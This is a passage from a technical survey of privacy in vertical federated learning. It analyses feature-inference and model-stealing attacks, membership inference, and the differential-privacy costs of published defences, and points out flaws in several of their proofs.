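Most published attacks assume that Alice knows the whole joint model and lacks only Bob's features. In *Feature Inference Attack on Model Predictions in Vertical Federated Learning*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2020) assume that she has the model's parameters and the final scores (the predicted probability of each class), and that encryption hides everything else.

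Their simplest attack is on logistic regression. For each class $j$, the model computes a weighted sum $z_j$ of both parties' features and turns the sums into probabilities $v_j$. Different sums can give the same probabilities, but the ratios of the probabilities fix the differences between the sums:

$$\ln v_j - \ln v_{j+1} = z_j - z_{j+1} .$$

With $k$ classes, Alice gets $k-1$ equations from one prediction. If Bob has at most $k-1$ features, she can generally solve for all of them.

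In an example by Luo and colleagues, a bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000. A partner company knows the customer's deposit $d$ and how often they shop online, $s$. The scores for three classes are 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049. After the bank subtracts its own share, it is left with

$$0.0003\,d + 0.01\,s = 2.434, \qquad -0.0002\,d + 0.03\,s = -1.511 .$$

The solution is $d \approx 8{,}012$ and $s \approx 3.05$. The true values are 8,000 and 3, and the difference is due to rounding. On a real data set with 11 classes, the attack recovered ten features without error.

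Even if Bob has more features than Alice has equations, the score narrows down the features' possible values. Suppose a yes/no prediction gives Alice the single equation $2x_1 + x_2 = 2.4$, and she knows that both features lie between 0 and 1. Then $x_1$ must be at least 0.7 and $x_2$ at least 0.4. Luo and colleagues choose the solution with the smallest length, here $(0.96, 0.48)$. Rassouli and colleagues choose the solution closest to one half in every feature, $(0.86, 0.68)$, and prove that on average this is never worse than guessing 0.5 for every feature. They also show that Bob can calculate the expected error of both attacks from his own data and coefficients, so he can check his exposure before he discloses the model.

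Decision trees need a different approach. Alice discards the branches that her own features rule out and keeps only the remaining paths that end in the predicted class. In another example by Luo and colleagues, two of five paths fit the bank's features, and only one of those ends in the predicted class, so the bank learns that the customer's deposit is above 5,000.

### Estimating features from many predictions

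Neural networks and random forests give no such simple equations, so Luo and colleagues train a *generator*, a network that takes Alice's features and some random numbers and outputs an estimate of Bob's features. For each prediction she has collected, Alice feeds the estimate and her own features into the joint model, compares the resulting score with the real one, and adjusts the generator to reduce the difference. The estimates are most accurate for features that correlate with Alice's.

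In a test on bank marketing data, the model was a logistic regression, Bob held 40% of the features, and all features were scaled to run from 0 to 1. The generator's mean squared error was 0.12, against 0.25 for random guesses. Random guesses are a weak baseline because their own variance adds to the error. Always guessing 0.5 would have given an error between about 0.16 and 0.18, depending on which of two random distributions the baseline used. A version of the generator that ignored Alice's features had an error of 0.17, which is no better than always guessing 0.5. So the model's scores and Alice's features together do help, but by less than the published comparison suggests.

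Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags (2022), in *Comprehensive Analysis of Privacy Leakage in Vertical Federated Learning During Prediction*, attack one prediction at a time. As in gradient inversion, they adjust a guess at Bob's features step by step until the model gives the observed score. On two data sets where Bob held 90% of the features, their error was between a third and a half of the equation-solving attack's. Both attacks get the same information from the score, so the improvement probably comes from the Adam optimizer, which takes a different route to a solution, or from stopping early. For logistic regression, plain gradient descent from a guess of zero would converge to the same smallest solution that Luo and colleagues choose.

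### When Alice lacks the model or the score

Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags also consider the case where Alice doesn't know Bob's part of the model. She needs the complete records of a few people, for instance employees who are customers of both organisations, along with their scores. She uses these to train a stand-in for Bob's model, then runs the attack as before. For logistic regression, she can solve for his weights once she has as many of these records as he has features. In their experiments, fewer than ten records were enough for a satisfactory attack on logistic regression and fewer than 25 for a small neural network. Jiang and colleagues suggest she could even make up the records, which would require getting false entries into Bob's database.

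Rassouli and colleagues solve the case without known records only for a single feature, and leave the case of several features open. For a linear model, the remixing argument answers much of that open question, since Alice can't recover several features exactly unless she knows something about them. Knowing each feature's range would be enough if she had as many independent scores as Bob has features, and if some patients came close to every combination of highest and lowest values. Even then, she couldn't tell which feature is which, or tell a feature's high values from its low ones.

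*Privacy Against Agnostic Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning* (Varasteh, 2023) describes an attack that needs the joint model's weights but not its score for the person attacked. Alice trains a classifier on her own features and labels, uses it to estimate the score the joint model would give, and solves for Bob's features using his weights, which she knows. This works for people whose scores she never requested, including everyone in the training data. On three of the data sets, the error was close to that of an attack with the true scores. Fitting the classifier to 50 or 100 real scores from other people reduced the error further, especially when Bob had few features. The attack was weak on data with nearly uncorrelated features.

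Alice learns from Bob how his features generally relate to hers, which is a different kind of risk from the privacy risk for every training record that Varasteh describes it as. She can then estimate his features for a patient much as a doctor might guess a patient's cholesterol from their age and weight. The estimate depends only on Alice's features for that patient and a model that is the same for everyone, so two patients who have identical features in Alice's data get identical estimates, however different their blood tests are.

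| Attack | What Alice knows of Bob's model | What else she needs | What she gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equation solving (Luo and colleagues) | All his weights | One set of scores | Exact values if he has fewer features than there are classes |
| Following the tree (Luo and colleagues) | The whole tree | One predicted class | Ranges for some features |
| Generator (Luo and colleagues) | The whole model | Many predictions | Estimates, best for features correlated with hers |
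| Gradient search (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags) | The whole model | One set of scores | Estimates, exact in the same cases as equation solving |
| Gradient search with a stand-in (Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags) | Nothing, though its structure helps | Complete records and scores of a few people | Estimates |
| Estimated scores (Varasteh) | All his weights | Her own labelled records | Estimates for people without scores |
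| Matching the range (Rassouli and colleagues) | The signs of his weight and the intercept | Many predictions | One feature, almost exactly |

In Assisted Learning, Bob keeps his models to himself, so attacks that need his weights fail unless he publishes them. But he sends Alice his own contribution to each prediction. In a system that returns only the joint score, she has to subtract her part to get his. This is easy if Bob is her only partner and she knows her part of the model, so returning only the joint score hides little in that case. With several partners, subtracting her part gives her only the total of their contributions.

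### Rounding, labels and limits on requests

Coarse rounding stops the exact attacks. With its three scores rounded to 0.87, 0.08 and 0.05, the bank would calculate a deposit of about 8,200 and 2.1 shopping trips instead of 3. Rounded to one decimal, the last score is 0, which has no logarithm. In tests by Luo and colleagues, rounding to one decimal made equation solving worse than random guessing, while rounding to three made little difference. Rounding hardly affected the generator, which learns from the overall pattern of scores rather than their precise values. *PRIVEE* (Madabushi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) found the same for gradient search on handwritten digits. With five organisations, rounding to one decimal raised the error only from 0.1097 to 0.1102.

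Bob and Alice can go further and agree that she receives only the predicted class. Jiang, Zhou and Grossklags report that this clearly weakened their attack, and it can't make the predictions less accurate. But Alice can no longer rank people. A hospital with five free beds on a monitored ward, for example, needs to rank its patients to find the five at the highest risk.

A malicious Alice can also recover a precise number from yes/no answers if the system lets her enter any values for her own features. Suppose the answer is yes when the two parties' contributions add up to more than zero, and Bob's contribution for a patient is 1.3. Alice gets a yes when she sets her own contribution to $-1$, a no at $-2$, and another no at $-1.5$, so she knows that Bob's is between 1 and 1.5. Each further request halves this interval, and ten more narrow it to less than 0.0005. She can do the same with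 rounded scores by searching for the point where the rounded value changes.

Madabushi and colleagues propose disguising scores without changing their order, so the predicted class stays the same. The simplest version multiplies each score by $1+u\sigma$, where $\sigma$ sets the strength and $u$ is a random number from a range that depends on the class's rank. With ten classes, $u$ is between 0.9 and 1 for the top class, between 0.8 and 0.9 for the second, and so on. In one comparison, the reconstruction error was up to 30 times as high as with the best competing defence.

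The disguise looks much weaker against an attacker who expects it. Alice can see which class scores highest, so she knows that its multiplier is between $1+0.9\sigma$ and $1+\sigma$. These differ by at most 11%, however large $\sigma$ is. If she doesn't know $\sigma$, she can estimate it because the true scores add to 1. She can then undo most of the scaling before she attacks. Madabushi and colleagues prove that repeated requests for the same patient weaken the disguise, because the smallest answer approaches a known multiple of the true score. They therefore call for a limit on repeats.

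Such a limit has to apply per patient. An overall limit does little to protect features, since one prediction is enough for equation solving or gradient search. A limit of one request per patient stops Alice from averaging out noise or narrowing down Bob's contribution, and it would rarely restrict an honest Alice.

Bob can also disguise his weights by secretly rotating his features before training, as Rassouli and colleagues propose. In logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights, the scores stay the same, but if Alice solves for his features, she gets the rotated ones. They calculate that her error is largest if the rotation reverses every sign. This works badly for features that run from 0 to 1, because her solutions would fall between $-1$ and 0 and she would know to reverse them. Varasteh suggests leaving her unsure whether Bob reversed the signs, but she could tell from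 the range of her solutions. A random rotation is safer, though Alice can still rule out some rotations if she knows the features' ranges.

### Copying one model

The same equations can be solved for the weights. Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, did this to online services that sell predictions. For a logistic regression with $p$ features, each score gives one linear equation:

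$$\ln\frac{v}{1-v} = x^\top w + b .$$

The model has $p$ weights and one intercept, so its predictions on $p+1$ random inputs almost always determine it. Researchers attacked models they had trained on Amazon and BigML, using between 650 and 4,013 requests, and produced copies that agreed with the original on every tested input. At BigML's prices at the time, 4,013 predictions cost between about $0.40 and $20. When a service returned only the predicted class, copying some kinds of model took up to 100 times as many requests.

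$p+1$ is so few queries that any useful service would have to allow them. But stealing a model this way requires choosing the inputs, or at least knowing them. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, lists data samples and the model's architecture among the requirements. Alice can't choose Bob's features for a patient, because he looks them up in his own records. She needs $p+1$ people whose features in Bob's records she already knows, or $p$ if the model has no intercept.

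A copied model is also less useful to her than to a BigML customer, because she would need a new patient's blood test to apply it, and only Bob has that. Its main value to her is that she can now infer everyone else's features from his predictions.

### Imitating Bob on any task

A copy of Bob's length-of-stay model is no help to a clinic that wants to predict infections. Alice might want to offer such a clinic the assistance that Bob would give, on any task it brings. In *Imitation Privacy*, Xian and colleagues measure how far she is from being able to do so:

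$$\rho = \mathbb{E}_{\text{tasks}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\tilde x}\; L\bigl(f^{\text{Alice}}_y(\tilde x),\; f^{\text{Bob}}_y(\tilde x)\bigr) .$$

Here $y$ is the label vector of a task, $f^{\text{Bob}}_y$ is the model Bob would fit to it, $f^{\text{Alice}}_y$ is Alice's imitation, and $\tilde x$ is a new case. For numerical predictions, $L$ can be the squared difference between Alice's and Bob's predictions, divided by the square of Bob's. If Alice imitates Bob perfectly, $\rho$ is 0 and he has no imitation privacy. If she always predicts zero, $\rho$ is 1. Since $\rho$ measures only one particular way of imitating Bob, another way might work better even when $\rho$ is high.

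With least squares, Alice can imitate Bob exactly on the training patients once $p$ queries have given her the hat matrix. She can also imitate him on a new patient if he has answered for that patient with the $p$ models from those queries. Let $V = XB$ be the training replies and $v = B^\top x$ the answers for the new patient. For any new labels $y$,

$$v^\top(V^\top V)^{-1}V^\top y = x^\top B\,(B^\top X^\top X B)^{-1}B^\top X^\top y = x^\top(X^\top X)^{-1}X^\top y ,$$

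which is exactly what Bob would predict. In the four-person example, take the new task $y = (3,2,0,1)$. Alice calculates $\tfrac73$ for the new patient who matched person 2, and so would Bob. She still doesn't know what his features are.

Xian and colleagues reach a similar conclusion less directly. In their third example, Alice knows the column space and covariance matrix of Bob's features, and she uses the covariance to find the matrix that relates her version of his table to the real one. The derivation has a gap. They write each query as $X\beta_t$ plus noise and then solve for the matrix using the vectors $\beta_t$, so Alice must know how her queries depend on Bob's real features. She can't get this from the covariance, which by itself determines the matrix only up to an unknown rotation.

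The covariance is not enough unless Alice knows $p$ such vectors, and then she doesn't need it, because with enough patients she could get Bob's table by dividing the replies by the coefficients. She needs the features in their original form only if a client brings her raw blood tests for patients Bob has never answered for. To recover that form, she needs outside knowledge, such as the true values of $p$ patients.

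For other fitting methods, Xian and colleagues suggest that Alice keep a library of queries and stored models. When a client brings a new task, she finds the most similar query and passes on the predictions of Bob's stored model for that query. The library may need to grow exponentially with the complexity of the possible tasks to cover them all. Their construction also generates the queries from functions of Bob's features, which Alice doesn't have.

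### How imitation privacy relates to differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much anyone can learn about a single protected record. Xian and colleagues give one example where Bob has differential privacy without imitation privacy, and another where the reverse is true.

For the first, Bob's feature lies between $-b$ and $b$. He adds Laplace noise with variance $\tau^2 = 8b^2/\alpha^2$ to every person's value and publishes the noisy column $\tilde X$, which is differentially private for each person with strength $\alpha$. Alice wants the coefficient that Bob would get from the clean data. The noise makes $\tilde X^\top\tilde X$ too large, by $\tau^2$ for each of the $n$ people, so she corrects for it:

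$$\hat\beta = (\tilde X^\top\tilde X - n\tau^2 I)^{-1}\,\tilde X^\top y .$$

As $n$ grows, this approaches Bob's coefficient. The published formula subtracts $\tau^2 I$ instead of $n\tau^2 I$, and without the factor $n$ the argument fails. If $b = 1$, $\alpha = 1$ and the feature is spread evenly over its range, the feature's variance is $\tfrac13$ and the noise variance is 8. Alice's coefficient would then approach 4% of the correct one, and $\rho$ would be about 0.92.

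With the right correction the example works, but for the same numbers Alice needs roughly 300,000 people before the typical error in the corrected variance falls to 10%. Xian and colleagues also say that the result holds for any distribution of labels, which is too strong if $L$ is the relative error. When the labels are unrelated to Bob's feature, his own coefficient is only chance variation, and Alice's noise doesn't become small relative to it.

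In the second example, Bob publishes one of his features. He then has no differential privacy at any level, since everyone's exact value is public. Xian and colleagues assert that his imitation privacy falls only slightly, but this depends on the tasks. If he has ten uncorrelated features that matter equally on average, Alice can account for a tenth of the variation in his predictions, and her relative error falls from 1 to about 0.9. If most tasks depend on the published feature, she can imitate him almost perfectly. Publishing one patient's complete record would be a safer example. It also destroys differential privacy, but Alice would learn very little from one record among 10,000 about how Bob would handle a new task.

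So neither guarantee implies the other. Bob needs differential privacy to protect his patients, and imitation privacy to protect his business.

### Whether a person was in the training data

*Membership inference* means finding out whether a particular person's record was used to train a model. Models usually fit the records they were trained on better than other records. In the basic test, an attacker who knows a person's label therefore guesses that their record was used in training if the model's loss on it is unusually small.

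For least squares, leverage determines how well this can work. If $r_i$ is person $i$'s residual and $r_i^{\text{out}}$ is the error the model would have made without them in the data, then

$$r_i = (1-h_{ii})\,r_i^{\text{out}} .$$

At the average leverage of 0.001 in the earlier example, being in the data reduces a person's error by only 0.1%, which nobody could detect. For someone with a leverage of 0.5, being in the data halves the error, so the people at risk are again the unusual ones. Models that memorise their training data, such as a fully grown decision tree, put everyone at risk.

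Luo and colleagues write that membership inference doesn't exist in vertical learning, because every party knows who is in the training data. That is true of Alice and Bob if they matched their records openly. But membership inference could work for an outsider who never saw the list, such as a clinic that buys predictions from the joint model. It could also work for Alice if the parties hid the overlap, for instance by training on the union of both lists.

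If Bob trained only on the people in Alice's query, the records of his patients outside the match did not affect his predictions. If he first trained part of his network on all his patients, or used their records to choose his settings, the patients outside the match may have affected his predictions, but the match doesn't tell Alice who they were.

Alice has a much easier way to find out whether someone is in Bob's records, which is to ask for a prediction. Bob can answer from the person's real features only if he has a record of that person, so a real answer reveals as much as a match between the two lists. Bob also learns from her request that the person is probably her patient.

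## How much random noise protects the exchanged values

Bob can blur his fitted values by adding random numbers to them before he replies, and Alice can do the same to her residuals. *Differential privacy* ties the amount of noise to a guarantee that holds whatever else the recipient knows. A randomised procedure $M$ is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private if, for any two neighbouring data sets $D$ and $D'$ and any set $S$ of possible outputs,

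$$\Pr[M(D)\in S] \;\le\; e^{\varepsilon}\,\Pr[M(D')\in S] + \delta .$$

Neighbouring data sets differ in one record. With $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0$, no output is more than 2.7 times as likely under one version of the record as under the other. If Alice thinks there is an even chance that a patient has high cholesterol, Bob's output can raise her estimate to at most 73%. A nonzero $\delta$ allows a small probability that the output reveals more than this, and $10^{-5}$ is a common choice.

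### What counts as one record

In an ordinary table, a record is a row. In vertical data nobody holds a whole row, and researchers have used at least four different units:

- *The whole person.* Neighbouring data sets differ in everything that all parties hold about one person.
- *One party's block.* They differ in what one party holds about one person, such as Bob's blood tests for patient 812.
- *The label.* They differ in one person's label, as in label differential privacy.
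- *One party's whole table.* They differ in everything that one party holds about everybody.

The same $\varepsilon$ means something different for each unit. Tang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Data Privatization in Vertical Federated Learning with Client-wise Missing Problem*, choose the second. If $X_{i,k}$ is what party $k$ holds about person $i$, they define the distance between two data sets as

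$$\Delta(X,X') = \bigl|\{(i,k) : X_{i,k}\neq X'_{i,k}\}\bigr| ,$$

and data sets at distance 1 are neighbours. They argue that the parties already know who is in the data, so only the contents of each block need hiding. The guarantee covers Bob's block for patient 812 even if Alice knows everything else about that patient and everything about everyone else. Guarantees for separate blocks add up. If three organisations each protect their own block with $\varepsilon = 1$, the whole person has a guarantee of $\varepsilon = 3$.

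This is a sensible unit for Alice and Bob, but the method that Tang and colleagues build on it does not meet their own definition. Each organisation compares every pair of people on each feature, flips each result with probability $1/(1+e^{\varepsilon})$, and turns the results into noisy ranks for the label holder, who uses them to generate synthetic data. With 1,000 people and $\varepsilon = 1$ for a feature, the organisation flips about 27% of the results. Each person takes part in 999 comparisons, and changing that person's value can alter all of them, so the privacy loss for one value can reach 999 rather than 1. In practice the flips largely cancel out, and the label holder learns each person's rank to within about 30 places.

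### Why fitted values are harder to protect than averages

The standard way to achieve $\varepsilon$-differential privacy for a number is to add Laplace noise with scale $\Delta/\varepsilon$, where $\Delta$ is the most that one record can change the number. The noise has a standard deviation of $\sqrt2\,\Delta/\varepsilon$.

Suppose Bob clips his predictions to the range from $-1$ to 1. If he releases only the average prediction for 10,000 patients, one patient can change it by at most 0.0002, and noise with a standard deviation of 0.00028 gives $\varepsilon = 1$. If he releases the prediction for a single patient, that patient can change it by up to 2, so the noise needs a standard deviation of 2.83 for the same $\varepsilon$, which is larger than the width of the range. Bob would then release a negative number 30% of the time even if the patient's true prediction were 1.

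An average over 10,000 patients obscures each patient's value, but a vector of fitted values has a separate entry for each patient. Tran, Castiglia and colleagues (2025) make the same comparison for split networks in *PBM-VFL*. In horizontal training, a server sees one noisy sum for a batch of $B$ people, and their bound on the privacy loss per person is divided by $B$. In vertical training, the label holder sees a separate noisy sum of the parties' outputs for each person. Hiding who is in the batch from the server can add some protection in horizontal training, but not in vertical training, where both sides must know whose records to use.

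Repeated rounds make the problem worse. Suppose Bob adds fresh noise with a standard deviation of 2.83 in each of 20 rounds, and a patient's prediction barely moves, as happens once block coordinate descent has nearly converged. If Alice averages the 20 replies, the standard deviation of the noise falls to $2.83/\sqrt{20} = 0.63$. Under *basic composition*, the privacy losses of successive releases add up, so 20 rounds at $\varepsilon = 1$ each give a total of $\varepsilon = 20$. To keep the total at 1, Bob must limit each round to $\varepsilon = 0.05$, which requires noise with a standard deviation of 56.6.

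Alice may still be able to average out the noise when the predictions change between rounds. If Bob has $p$ features and uses a linear model, each patient's predictions over the rounds are a weighted sum of the same $p$ patterns. With thousands of patients, she can estimate these patterns if the noise isn't too large, then fit each patient's replies to them. This multiplies the noise by about $\sqrt{p/20}$, so the error is again 0.63 with one feature and about 2 with ten.

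Bob can save some noise through more careful accounting. *Advanced composition* allows a small failure probability $\delta'$ and bounds the total over $k$ rounds by

$$\varepsilon\sqrt{2k\ln(1/\delta')} + k\varepsilon(e^{\varepsilon}-1) .$$

For 20 rounds and $\delta' = 10^{-5}$, this does not reduce the noise required, since the standard deviation would have to be 63. For the 450 rounds of the forest-fire run, it reduces the required standard deviation from about 1,270 to 300. Gaussian noise with exact accounting needs a smaller standard deviation over 20 rounds, about 33, but that is still more than 16 times the width of the range.

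All these figures assume that a patient's record affects only that patient's prediction, but in a fitted model it affects everyone's. In the first four-patient example, Bob's blood test was $(2,0,0,-2)$, and the query $(1,-1,1,-1)$ gave the fitted values $(1,0,0,-1)$. If patient 1's result had been 1, the fitted values would have been $(0.6,0,0,-1.2)$, which changes patient 4's value too. Each such shift is tiny in a large data set, but Laplace noise has to be scaled to their total. With 10,000 patients, a shift of 0.0002 in everyone else's value adds up to about 2, as much as the patient's own value can change.

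Noise of 2.83 is therefore a minimum. For a full guarantee, Bob also has to limit how much each record influences the model, either by training it with differential privacy or by adding noise to the records before training.

### Drawing the noise once

Long and colleagues take the second approach part of the way. In their method for partly overlapping patient lists, Bob draws a table of noise $\Xi$ once, adds it to his features $X$, and from then on sends

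$$(X+\Xi)\beta$$

for whatever coefficients $\beta$ he has at the time. Alice likewise adds noise to each label once. Averaging over rounds no longer helps either side, because the noise is the same every time. Alice can at best recover the noisy table. An all-zero row no longer stands out either, since it now contains noise.

Reusing the same noise can make the fitted values much less noisy. Suppose Bob has ten features, each clipped to the range from $-1$ to 1, and wants $\varepsilon = 1$ for a patient's whole row. The row can change by 20 in total, so each feature needs Laplace noise with a standard deviation of 28.3. If his coefficients are all 0.1, the noise in a fitted value has a standard deviation of 8.9, however many rounds follow. With fresh noise in each round, the standard deviation was 56.6 for only 20 rounds. Reuse helps less if one coefficient is much larger than the others,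 because the noise in the ten features then doesn't average out.

In a supplement, Long and colleagues prove a formal guarantee for Gaussian noise. If Bob first shortens any patient's feature vector that is longer than $\Delta_X$, releasing the noisy table is $(\varepsilon,\delta)$-differentially private for each row as long as the noise has a standard deviation of at least

$$\tau = \frac{2\Delta_X\sqrt{2\ln(1.25/\delta)}}{\varepsilon}, \qquad 0<\varepsilon<1 .$$

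Anything Bob computes from the noisy table alone keeps this guarantee, a property called *post-processing*. The guarantee doesn't extend to his messages in the protocol, because he calculates $\beta$ partly from his clean features. The theorem therefore covers only the one-time release, not the training run, and Long and colleagues leave a guarantee for the full protocol to future work. Bob could extend the guarantee to the training run by using the noisy table for everything, but this would reduce accuracy further.

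The noise in their simulations is also far below what the theorem requires. They give each of three organisations 300 features with a standard deviation of 1 and add noise with a standard deviation between 0.3 and 0.5. A typical row of 300 such features has a length of about 17, so for $\varepsilon$ just under 1 and $\delta = 10^{-5}$, the formula requires noise with a standard deviation of about 168.

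Predictions stayed accurate with the small amounts of noise tested. In one simulation with 550 people, the mean squared error rose from 2.01 to 2.13, and on the Alzheimer's data it rose from 0.561 to 0.567. Discarding incomplete records from the Alzheimer's data would have given a much larger error of 0.861. Noise affected conclusions about individual features more than it affected predictions. In another simulation with 550 people, confidence intervals for the features that mattered became 46% wider, and the share of real effects that the method detected fell from 93% to 68%.

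The same small amounts of noise hide little from a partner with outside knowledge. A yes/no feature that half the patients have takes the values 1 and $-1$ after standardising. If Alice manages to isolate the noisy column, she can read a positive number as yes and a negative one as no. With noise of 0.5 she would be right for 97.7% of patients, and with noise of 0.3 for more than 99.9%.

### Noise on residuals

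Diao and colleagues test *interval privacy* as an alternative to adding Laplace noise to Alice's pseudo-residuals. With this method, the owner of a number releases a range that contains it. In a simple version, the owner reports whether the number is above or below a random cut-off.

| Task | Alice alone | With partners, no protection | Laplace noise | Interval privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes progression (error, lower is better) | 59.7 | 42.7 | 52.2 | 51.8 |
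| Wine varieties (accuracy) | 63.9% | 96.5% | 88.2% | 95.8% |
| Small photographs, CIFAR-10 (accuracy) | 46.3% | 74.3% | 56.8% | 69.2% |
| 3D shapes, ShapeNet55 (accuracy) | 81.3% | 84.1% | 46.7% | 58.0% |

Interval privacy was usually more accurate than Laplace noise, but both left Alice worse off than working alone on the same three of the twelve tasks. Interval privacy also gives a different guarantee. Its reports are always true, so some of them rule out a label completely, which no message can do under differential privacy with $\delta = 0$. Suppose a patient with a complication has a pseudo-residual of 0.7 and the report places it above 0.2. Bob then knows that the label is yes, because a patient without the complication always has a negative pseudo-residual.

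Diao and colleagues report the Laplace results for $\alpha = 1$ without adding up the privacy loss over rounds. If each round has $\varepsilon = 1$ for a yes/no label, basic composition gives a total $\varepsilon$ of 10 after ten rounds. Under that guarantee, Bob's odds on the label could change by a factor of up to about 22,000.

A robustness test gives some idea of how accuracy changes when partners add noise to their own predictions. Half of the organisations added Gaussian noise to their outputs during training and prediction. With noise of standard deviation 1, accuracy on the small photographs fell from 74.3% to 61.0%, and with 5 it fell to 57.3%. It would have fallen to 45.4% and 23.3% if Alice had simply averaged the replies instead of giving the noisy partners less weight. This weighting doesn't work when Bob is her only partner, or when everyone adds noise.

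### Noise on the model and on split networks

In De Jong and colleagues' version of block coordinate descent, each party adds a random term to the function it minimises during fitting, a method called *objective perturbation*. They report usable predictions on artificial and real data with single-digit values of $\varepsilon$, at some loss of accuracy. Objective perturbation is designed to protect the coefficients. The parties exchange fitted values, which are calculated by multiplying those coefficients by the patients' features again, so a guarantee for the coefficients does not by itself cover the fitted values.

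Hu and colleagues tested noise with a standard deviation above 10 against label inference. As a rough measure of the privacy this gives, Laplace noise of standard deviation 10 on a quantity between $-2$ and 2 gives $\varepsilon = 0.57$ per message, or a total of 17 over 30 passes through the data.

Tran and colleagues' method builds the noise into rounding. Each party's network produces outputs between $-1$ and 1. For an output $x$, the party flips $b$ biased coins that come up heads with probability $\tfrac12 + \beta x$ and reports the number of heads. Secure computation, which the next section covers, reveals only the sum of the parties' counts. After rescaling, the noise in this sum has variance $M/(4\beta^2 b)$ for $M$ parties.

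On CIFAR-10, with four parties that each held a quarter of every photograph, $b = 16$ gave almost the same test accuracy as training without noise. Tran and colleagues express the privacy level in terms of $b$ and $\beta$, and their bound contains an unspecified constant. We can estimate $\varepsilon$ for one party's block, with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, by treating the noise as Gaussian. The estimates in the table are for the worst case, where all 16 outputs for a photograph could change by their full range in every pass.

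| $\beta$ | Passes needed for 80% training accuracy | Approximate total $\varepsilon$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 442 | 700 |
| 0.10 | 41 | 300 |
| 0.15 | 30 | 460 |
| No noise | 21 | No guarantee |

The noisiest setting has the largest total privacy loss. Halving $\beta$ from 0.10 to 0.05 cuts the loss per pass to about a quarter, but training then takes almost eleven times as many passes. None of these totals gives a meaningful privacy guarantee, and they leave out the effect of one person's features on the party's network, which the party trains without further noise.

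Tran and colleagues' proof of a stronger guarantee for a party's whole table misapplies *parallel composition*, the rule that privacy losses don't add up when separate releases concern separate records. The rule applies only when neighbouring data sets differ in just one of those records. If a party's whole table changes, everyone's outputs can change, so the losses add up over all the people in the data. The comparison with noise that each party adds on its own also favours their method too much. The baseline gives every party noise with variance $2M/(b\beta^2)$, eight times the variance in the securely computed total, although equal variance would give roughly equal protection.

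### Noise that cancels out

For boosted trees, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bilateral Differentially Private Vertical Federated Boosted Decision Trees*, try to avoid most of the accuracy loss with noise that disappears in the sums that matter. To evaluate a cut-off, Bob needs the sum of Alice's residual-like gradients over the people on one side of it. A message works like this:

1. For each possible cut-off, Bob makes $W$ random vectors. Their entries nearly cancel out over the people below the cut-off and are free to vary for the others.
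2. Alice multiplies these vectors by secret random weights, adds the result to her gradients $g$, and sends him the masked vector.
3. Bob adds up the entries below the cut-off. The noise mostly disappears, and he gets a good estimate of the true sum.

They report training speeds 4.8 to 6.7 times as high in their comparisons, and under a strict privacy setting their label attack was right only 51% of the time. They also prove that each of Alice's messages is differentially private. But the proof treats the noise as unknown to Bob, who made the vectors himself. If $B_1$ and $B_2$ hold his vectors for two cut-offs, and $c_1$ and $c_2$ are Alice's secret weights, he receives

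$$g + B_1c_1 \quad\text{and}\quad g + B_2c_2 .$$

The difference, $B_1c_1 - B_2c_2$, contains no gradients. With 10,000 people and ten vectors per cut-off, it gives Bob 10,000 equations for 20 unknown weights. He solves for the weights, subtracts the noise, and recovers Alice's exact gradient for every person. The attack generally works whenever $2W$ is no larger than the number of people. A semi-honest Bob can carry it out, and the reported attack accuracy of 51% does not measure how well an attacker who uses this knowledge would do.

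Even if Bob did not know the vectors, the guarantee would be hard to use. It protects everyone's gradients at once, and for $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 10^{-5}$ the noise left in a sum would be about ten times the sum's largest possible value. It also covers only one message, while training a set of trees requires messages for every cut-off at every branch.

The table lists the tested methods. Their privacy levels are not comparable because they refer to different units and most omit the total over rounds.

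| Method | What gets the noise | Noise or privacy level | Data and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laplace noise (Diao and colleagues) | Alice's pseudo-residuals | $\alpha = 1$ | CIFAR-10: accuracy falls from 74.3% to 56.8% |
| Objective perturbation (De Jong and colleagues) | The function each party minimises | Single-digit $\varepsilon$ | Artificial and real data: usable predictions, some loss |
| Noisy gradients (Hu and colleagues) | Each person's part of the gradient | Standard deviation above 10 | Handwritten digits: over 90% accuracy in most settings |
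| One-time noise (Long and colleagues) | Features and labels | Standard deviation 0.3 to 0.5 | Simulated data: error rises from 2.01 to 2.13 |
| Noisy rounding (Tran and colleagues) | Outputs of each party's network | $b = 16$, $\beta = 0.1$; $\varepsilon$ of roughly 300 | CIFAR-10: 41 passes instead of 21 |
| Cancelling noise (Zhang and colleagues) | Alice's gradients | $(\varepsilon,\delta)$ per message, but Bob can remove the noise | Six data sets: label attack right 51% of the time |

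### Many accurate answers about the same people

*Revealing Information while Preserving Privacy* (Dinur and Nissim, 2003) shows that there is a limit to how far Bob can avoid heavy noise by releasing only sums over many people. In the paper's setting, each of $n$ people has a secret yes or no, and an attacker asks how many people in a chosen group have a yes. Each answer may be wrong by up to $E$.

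If the attacker asks about every possible group and has unlimited computing power, it can reconstruct all but at most $4E$ of the secrets. It picks any list of yeses and noes whose count for every group is within $E$ of the answer it received. Consider the group of people whom the list marks yes but whose true value is no. The list's count for this group is the group's size, and the true count is zero. Both counts are within $E$ of the answer, so the group has at most $2E$ members. The same argument applies to the people whom the list marks no but whose true value is yes.

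Asking about every group is impossible in practice, but a second theorem shows that an attacker doesn't need to. If the errors are much smaller than $\sqrt n$, the attacker can use linear programming, a standard optimisation method, to reconstruct nearly all the secrets from about $n(\log n)^2$ random groups. For 10,000 people, $\sqrt n$ is 100. An error of 10 in a count of several thousand would hide any one person in that count, but it does not protect the data once the attacker has enough counts.

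Such sums occur in the protocols here. If Alice sends a query of zeros and ones, the gradient Bob returns contains, up to sign, the sums of his features over the people with a 1. The theorem doesn't show that an honest run of 20 rounds is unsafe, since it requires roughly a million counts at this size, but it does mean that Bob can't keep answering accurately forever. Differential privacy satisfies this limit automatically. For 10,000 counts and a total of $\varepsilon = 1$ with $\delta = 10^{-5}$, Gaussian noise needs a standard deviation of about 370 per count, well above 100. Alice doesn't need this kind of reconstruction when she receives fitted values, because they already give her a number for each person.

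### Whether a formal guarantee is worth its cost

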